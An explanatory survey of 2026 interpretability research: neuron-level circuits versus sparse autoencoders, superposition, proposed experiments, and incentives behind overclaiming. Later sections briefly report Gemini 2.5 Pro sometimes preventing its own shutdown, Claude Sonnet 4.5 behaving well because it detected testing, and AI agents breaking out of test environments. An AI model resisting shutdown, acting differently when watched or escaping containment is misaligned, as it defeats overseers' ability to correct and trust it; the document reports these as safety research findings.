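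The main alternative to analysing neurons is to analyse the entries of a learned dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two as parts of a circuit in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Their main task was choosing a verb that matches its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the parts of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the choice between singular and plural, kept the top ones and set the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which made neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits.

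Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAEs because they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as the baseline, and those coordinates are not neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better ranking method closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on one network. The task is narrow, though, with four types of sentence and 40 test pairs for each. The results also don't show that each of the 200 neurons has only one function, because a neuron that helps with verbs could do something unrelated in other text.

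In a second experiment, the researchers traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An automatic search found 257 important neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

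Adjusting one neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions. This is strong evidence that some neurons have a clear role, but the 23 neurons were hand-picked, so we can't infer much about typical neurons from them. Even in this group, one of the neurons for saying "Austin" had a description about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

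In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical safety tasks. They chose the neurons using descriptions, example passages and an analysis of the neurons' outputs, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training.

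These results make neurons a sensible first thing to try, since they are already part of the model. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new kind of learned dictionary with neurons, a baseline that a lot of SAE research left out. Their recommendation would be right even if superposition were true.

### One model, one threshold and ordinary text

The percentages for language models come from very few networks. The 90% estimate is from Qwen3-32B, while the 2.9% rise in loss is from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a different design. Cammarata reports similar results in other models, including the much larger Kimi K3.

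inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The test fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Six of the models were mixtures of experts. The other 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole of each MLP layer. The dense models came from four families:

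| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in every model family. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose twentyfold.

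Even the largest Gemma model therefore needed nearly three times the share that Goodfire reported. Part of the difference comes from how Goodfire counted. Its model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact and did not count. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

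The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If a router sends an expert only tokens about chemistry, the neurons in that expert will seem to be about chemistry, however they would respond to other tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The test did not cover Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result might not hold there.

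The title of inneratom-ai's post overstates the result, as Cammarata's title does. A larger model stores more knowledge, so it might use more neurons for each token even if every neuron had a single clear function. The test shows that Goodfire's sparsity figure doesn't hold for other models, but it doesn't measure how many functions each neuron has. The numbers still matter to anyone who hopes to read a model's thoughts neuron by neuron, because that would mean reading 286,000 neurons per token.

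The choice of text is another setting. testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but pointed out that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Average loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to such behaviour. If deleting weak activations quadruples the loss, from 2 to 8, on one token in 10,000, the average rises by only 0.0006, or 0.03%, which would be impossible to see within a rise of 2.9%. Average loss is the wrong measure if that token determines whether the model deceives someone.

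### Clean neurons in a crowded residual stream

Even if most neurons turn out to be clean, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models near full capacity have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Linsefors gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
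- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Correcting the errors caused by interference is probably not worth the cost.
- A Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The neuron counts in Llama 3.1 8B support the second reason. The model has 32 MLP layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. They all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 neurons per dimension. If most neurons write something different, their output directions have to overlap. Clean neurons therefore make crowding in the stream more likely.

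The fourth reason is weaker, because the number of parts may depend on the method used to split the weights. Researchers who counted SAE entries as evidence for superposition had the same problem, though they were arguing for the opposite conclusion.

Shone and Dunlap provide more direct evidence about neurons. If a neuron served two unrelated features, its output vector would tend to contain both, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Superposition in neurons does not predict such a low figure, so this is stronger evidence against it than the ablation result. The figure depends on whether their tool for interpreting output vectors can detect a faint second concept, and on which concepts they judged to be unrelated.

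They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that an output has roughly the same meaning in most layers. The researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, and in this sense facts were spread over many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be distributed without being stored in a meaningless code.

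A crowded stream would still be a problem for the claim that whole networks are clean, because neurons communicate through it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain how crowding can mislead researchers even when they understand every component. The connection between two components depends on how much the direction one writes to overlaps with the direction the other reads from. In a crowded stream, even unrelated components will overlap, so they look connected. But the connection may do nothing useful, and the two may never be active on the same text.

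The paper, from Anthropic, appeared in August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay. It treats the older view, that neurons are polysemantic, as settled, but its point about connections doesn't depend on that view. To understand a network, researchers need to know which of the apparent connections between neurons matter, and they couldn't learn that from a list of 458,752 accurate neuron descriptions.

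### What the critics dispute

This distinction explains part of the reaction to the essay. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. He also thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Hilton's is about explaining how a model works, while Cammarata's is about whether a neuron has a main job that someone could name.

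Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" still seems a fair description of recursive generalization, but it is too harsh for the broader claim that neurons are useful units, which Arora and colleagues had already supported with controlled comparisons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). South African experts told van Rooyen that the findings were unverified (*AI's black box may not be so black after all*, 2026). The outside work published later in November bears on some of the findings. Nobody outside Goodfire has yet published a check of the 90% estimate, though inneratom-ai has announced one.

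### Experiments that could separate the theories

Checking the 90% estimate would not settle why the remaining neurons have several jobs. For that, researchers need to know whether things that share a neuron are more closely related than chance would produce. They could find out as follows:

1. Pick several hundred neurons at random and list the different things each responds to, down to a threshold fixed in advance.
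2. Have people or AI agents describe each thing separately, without seeing the neuron's other jobs.
3. Pair up descriptions from the same neuron. Then make false pairs from different neurons in the same layer.
4. Ask new judges, who don't know which pairs are real, whether the two things in each pair are related.

If neurons combine things arbitrarily, the judges should find real pairs no more related than false ones. If recursive generalization is right, the judges should find real pairs much more related. The false pairs are the null baseline, showing how often an imaginative judge finds a link between any two things.

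Suppose the judges call 60% of real pairs related and 15% of false ones. If r is the share of real pairs that are truly related, and the rest behave like false pairs, then

0.60 = r + (1 − r) × 0.15

which gives r = 0.53. About half of the mixtures would be related and half arbitrary. If the judges also called 55% of the false pairs related, r would fall to 0.11, and recursive generalization would explain very little.

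A low r would count against Cammarata's claim, but it would not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that rotation can also make neurons look mixed.

To test for superposition itself, researchers could plant features in a small language model's training text. They might invent 10,000 two-token names, give each a random fact, and train a model with only 2,000 neurons, along with wider and narrower versions. Because the facts are random, neurons would have no real relationships to generalise across, and the researchers would know exactly how many facts each model had to learn. If superposition occurs, narrower models should put more unrelated names on each neuron, and later parts of the model should decode the combinations. If Cammarata's account is right, neurons should group names that share something, such as a token, and the narrowest models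 should fail to learn many of the facts.

This second experiment would show what a language model does when it has too few neurons, but not whether ordinary models have too few. To find that out, researchers would still need the blind test on models trained on ordinary text.

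## Incentives that encourage overclaiming

The title of Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further than the conclusion of Goodfire's own companion paper. Overclaiming means stating a conclusion that is stronger than the evidence for it, whatever the motive. A researcher who finds superposition in one small model and claims that all networks use it has overclaimed, even if that turns out to be true.

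Overclaiming is different from honest error, though one paper can contain both. When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted activations into bins in 2017, they made an honest error by thinking this measured how much information each layer held. They overclaimed when they presented the two phases as a general feature of deep networks after experiments with one activation function. That claim would have gone beyond their evidence even if the binning had measured information correctly.

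Bold conjecture is fine if the writer labels it. A 2014 paper on dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, compared the method to sexual reproduction. The comparison is far-fetched, but it appears in a section called "Motivation", where readers would not mistake it for a finding. Cammarata's essay is partly a labelled conjecture and partly an overclaim. Cammarata calls it "informal" and a "working hypothesis" at the top of the page, but the title and opening summary state the conclusion without qualification, and many more people see a title than a label.

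### Measuring the gap between claims and evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare what interpretability papers say with what their methods can support. They use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from correlations, to the average effects of interventions, to what would have happened on one particular input. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Some of their examples are:

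| Method | The claim researchers want to make | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Its entries are a unique set of concepts | A few entries at a time can approximately rebuild the activations |
| Automatic description of an entry | The entry represents the concept in the description | The description predicts when the entry is active on new text |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Deleting the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

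Joshi and colleagues describe such mismatches as a recurring pattern in the literature, though the table doesn't show how common they are.

Lin and Liu, who want papers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, found no falsification tests in their hand-picked sample of ten papers. Three papers partly checked how sensitive their conclusions were, and seven did not check at all. In the larger audit of 30 papers, two coders with the same instructions agreed on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time, so the exact counts mean little.

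Both papers describe a gap between claims and evidence, but they can't show that incentives caused it, because a researcher may overclaim out of enthusiasm or through careless writing. The evidence for each incentive has to come from other sources, and most of it is weaker than people's confidence about incentives would suggest.

### Credit for general theories

A theory about all networks can interest everyone in the field, while a finding about one attention head interests the few people who study it. New researchers will copy the papers they have read, so this difference in readership can fill the field with overclaims even if nobody exaggerates on purpose. Suppose 20 of 100 papers present a general theory, the other 80 report a narrow finding, and each general paper gets five times as many readers as each narrow one. The general papers then account for 100 of every 180 readings, or 56%,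 although they are a fifth of the papers.

The problem predates the current theories. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four bad habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and using words loosely. One of their examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that makes networks easier to train. Its inventors attributed its success to a concept they never defined precisely. Other papers repeated the explanation as fact, and later experiments cast doubt on it.

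Lipton and Steinhardt blamed overclaiming and similar habits on the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and rewards from the press and investors. They had noticed that media coverage of research sometimes attracted investment. They wrote the paper for a debate workshop and said they were not aiming for balance. They drew their examples mainly from established researchers, to avoid harming students who could not easily reply, and admitted to the same habits themselves. The paper is a good description of these habits by two insiders, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

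### The rise and fall of sparse autoencoders

Chris Potts, who helped create AxBench, dates the field's enthusiasm for SAEs from about May 23, 2024, when Golden Gate Claude went online, to March 26, 2025, when Google DeepMind published its negative results on SAEs. By his account, people in that period often said "mechanistic interpretability" when they meant SAEs, and some junior researchers were baffled by the suggestion that other methods might suit a problem better.

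Potts argues that experiments could not have justified the convergence on SAEs. In August 2024 he wrote publicly that it seemed premature, because SAEs had no record of success that would justify neglecting the alternatives. He made this criticism before the poor results came in, whereas many people criticised SAEs afterwards.

It is hard to blame anyone in particular for this overclaiming. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged serious limitations in the paper behind Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic's public announcement was bolder, and researchers in the field acted more boldly still. Researchers can collectively overcommit to a theory even when most of their papers are careful, because they treat the existence of earlier projects as evidence when they start new ones.

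Attention to large laboratories probably made overclaiming worse. A laboratory that gets wide attention for whatever it publishes has less need to run comparisons before people adopt its method. Cost may also have contributed. Potts estimates that retraining the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost more than $200,000 in computing, not counting the cost of running the model itself, so most outsiders had to work with what the laboratories released.

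Potts also says that negative evaluations carried little weight until influential people inside the SAE movement agreed with them, after which opinion changed abruptly. The timing fits this, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that researchers changed their minds because four poor results arrived within two months. AxBench and the study of random transformers appeared in January 2025, the study of 113 datasets in February, and DeepMind's post in March.

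Insiders and outsiders also overlapped. Two members of DeepMind's team helped write the study of 113 datasets, and DeepMind cited AxBench among its reasons for giving SAEs lower priority, so outside criticism clearly influenced some insiders. Potts may still be right about everyone else, who could have waited for DeepMind before taking AxBench seriously. Counting new SAE projects each month would help test this, although any change would show up late because projects take months to finish. Potts also has an obvious interest in the story, as a creator of one of the neglected evaluations, and has described part of the complaint about Anthropic as sour grapes.

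### DeepMind's change of strategy

Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. One example is extracting a secret that other researchers have trained a model to keep.

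The post describes in unusual detail how a capable team can spend a year without finding out whether its main idea is right. The team worked on SAEs for much of 2024, hoping they would give a readable version of any activation. It judged new SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active entries. The scores improved, but nobody knew what they meant, because perfect reconstruction was never likely and the team had no way to say how much error was acceptable. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, the team learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped.

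The team learned much more once it tested SAE probes on unfamiliar data. It had predicted that the probes would do better there, but this prediction mostly failed. The team still calls SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, such as signs that a model recognises which people and places it knows about. The team gave SAEs lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment.

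The best evidence for any of these incentives comes from researchers who responded to it themselves. Without a shared measure of success, researchers can improve a number they chose themselves and honestly report progress. The DeepMind team adds that interpretability researchers, "including ourselves", are strongly drawn to fancy techniques. In one case, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes prevented its own shutdown while solving maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

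But this account was written in hindsight by people who now recommend a different approach. Their main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in Anthropic's alignment tests partly because it detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers suppressed this awareness, misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. A simple steering direction suppressed it at least as well as SAEs did. The result is useful, but one success doesn't show that a whole strategy is better.

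Proxy tasks also create incentives. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and then compete with methods that skip it. The work that survives is the work that performs best on the task, and it may not explain the model. The DeepMind team accepts part of this danger. A lie detector that detects only explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark and miss a model that deceives people strategically.

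### Publishing without formal review

Much of the field's best-known work appeared on company websites and forums. The evidence that this causes overclaiming is weak, though the mechanism seems obvious, since no reviewer can ask a company to soften a title before publication. Lin and Liu judged that five of the ten papers they examined treated a score as support for a causal claim, including both papers from Anthropic's own site and three of the eight from elsewhere. The difference is in the expected direction, but two papers are too few to establish it.

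Formal review also misses a lot. According to Lan and colleagues, both of the conflicting accounts of how networks combine permutations had passed peer review. Researchers can also use forums to publish work that conference reviewers often don't want, including DeepMind's negative results and Redwood Research's doubts about its own method. Conference review might well have improved the title of Cammarata's essay, but it would also have delayed the outside tests that followed within weeks.

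### Commercial stakes and the demand for reassurance

According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (November 2026), OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with the startup several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. A companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, reports that the talks covered an acquisition or a partnership and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. On November 16, OpenAI named Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as one of four outside groups that would evaluate its models and safeguards.

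These reports show that a lot of money can depend on how people view an interpretability company. They are not evidence about why Cammarata wrote the essay or chose its title. It also isn't clear which theory would be best for such a company's business. If neurons are easy to read, customers may trust a company that reads them, but they may also decide to do it themselves.

Medicine has better evidence on the effects of commercial stakes. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their own results, which is close to a direct measure of overclaiming. Interpretability researchers could run the same comparison, with judges who see a paper's results and conclusions but not its authors'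 employers. The medical finding makes a similar effect plausible in interpretability, but researchers can't use it to estimate the size of that effect.

The desire for reassurance affects readers as well as researchers. *MIT Technology Review* reported that Cammarata's essay appeared after a summer in which groups of AI agents broke out of their test environments, leaving the industry eager for better oversight. One researcher called the essay a major moment in the history of science and another called it the most important AI paper of the year, according to a summary in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Such praise rewards good news before anyone has checked it. But alarming claims about AI get attention too, so demand for striking results probably matters more than demand for reassurance.

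### Reasons to doubt that the incentives favour overclaiming

Debunking also earns credit. AxBench made its creators well known by showing that a famous method performed worse than simple ones, and papers on dead salmon and "illusions" attract plenty of readers. Such work helps correct exaggerated theories, but the same rewards encourage exaggerated refutations, or at least exaggerated titles, such as the original title of Heap and colleagues' study of random transformers and the title of inneratom-ai's reply to Goodfire. Two opposite overclaims don't average out to the truth, and they may partly explain why opinion on SAEs turned so quickly.

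Potts is critical of the enthusiasm for SAEs but thinks interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than people in any other area of AI. After reports that some supposed breakthroughs came from test questions leaking into the training data, researchers who fine-tune language models carried on without declaring a crisis. DeepMind's public change of strategy supports Potts's view. A commenter thanked Nanda for it because "most people pivot quietly". But worrying about overclaiming doesn't prevent it, and nobody seems to have measured whether interpretability papers overstate their results more or less than other AI papers do.

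The most serious counterargument is that science needs people who commit to bold theories early. Another commenter on DeepMind's post imagined Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Researchers who committed to SAEs released public collections of them, improved training methods and made some real discoveries. They also made the evidence against SAEs possible, because nobody could have run AxBench without large, trained SAEs.

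This is a good argument for letting some researchers pursue a theory beyond the evidence, and a poor one for everybody pursuing the same theory. Suppose ten teams can choose between two methods. One has a 50% chance of being workable and the other 30%, and each team has a 30% chance of succeeding with a workable method. If all ten choose the first, the chance that at least one succeeds is

0.5 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 49%

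If six teams choose the first method and four choose the second, the methods have a 44% and a 23% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 57%. The field does better when it spreads its effort, even though everyone agrees that the first method is more likely to succeed. The example also shows that teams can commit to a bold idea without overclaiming, because the four teams on the second method can say openly that it will probably fail.

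### What the remedies would have caught

Preregistration means publishing a plan for a study, including what would count as success, before running it. Some psychology journals go further and accept a study for publication based on its plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens reported in 2021 that 44% of such studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses when publication is guaranteed, but the gap is so large that some of it almost certainly comes from removing the pressure to succeed.

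Applied to cases from interpretability, the usual remedies would have caught different problems:

| Problem | Preregistration | Replication on different networks | Published negative results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression in the information bottleneck theory depended on tanh | No, the predicted pattern appeared | Yes | Only if someone had already tried ReLU and said nothing |
| SAEs lost to simpler methods | Yes, if the plan named a practical task | Partly, by showing that it was not one model's fault | Yes, if other teams had already seen it |
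| Causal scrubbing had no pass mark | Yes | No | No |
| The first example of superposition was a single car circuit | No | Yes | Yes, if people had looked for similar circuits and failed |

Preregistration would have helped most with SAEs. A plan registered in early 2024 to test them on unfamiliar data and compare them with linear probes could have saved the field about a year. Preregistration suits exploratory work much less well, because researchers who don't yet know what to look for can't say what would count as finding it. It also can't fix a badly designed test. McCann's results, for example, passed three thresholds, but the passes were meaningless.

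Replication on a different network would have caught the most important theoretical failures. The value of publishing negative results is harder to judge because nobody knows how many exist. If most teams do change direction quietly, several may have found SAEs disappointing well before March 2025.

All of these remedies depend on people doing work that brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues propose to change that with a public platform for continuous community auditing. Anyone could attach a replication, a failed experiment or a small correction to a published claim, and readers would find them all in one place. Contributors would build a public record of this work, as programmers do on GitHub, which they could show to employers. The community would turn useful checks into guidelines, each with its own page where people could dispute it. Software would track which claims depend on which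 assumptions and warn everyone following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false.

The proposal addresses a real weakness. When Heap and colleagues' paper on random transformers was drawing attention, co-author Lucy Farnik wrote on social media that another researcher's interpretation was probably right. Someone who found only the paper would have missed her comment. Tracking assumptions would have been even more valuable. If people had recorded in 2020 how much of the case for superposition depended on one car circuit, someone might have gone back to check it before 2026.

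The proposed platform would have done less about SAEs. The criticism was already public in August 2024, and people who ignored Potts on social media could have ignored him there too. The platform would also recommend claims and highlight popular topics, which could direct still more attention to famous laboratories. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on active users and has none yet. A reasonable first trial would have volunteers audit a random sample of new papers and count the serious problems they find before anyone publishes a critique.
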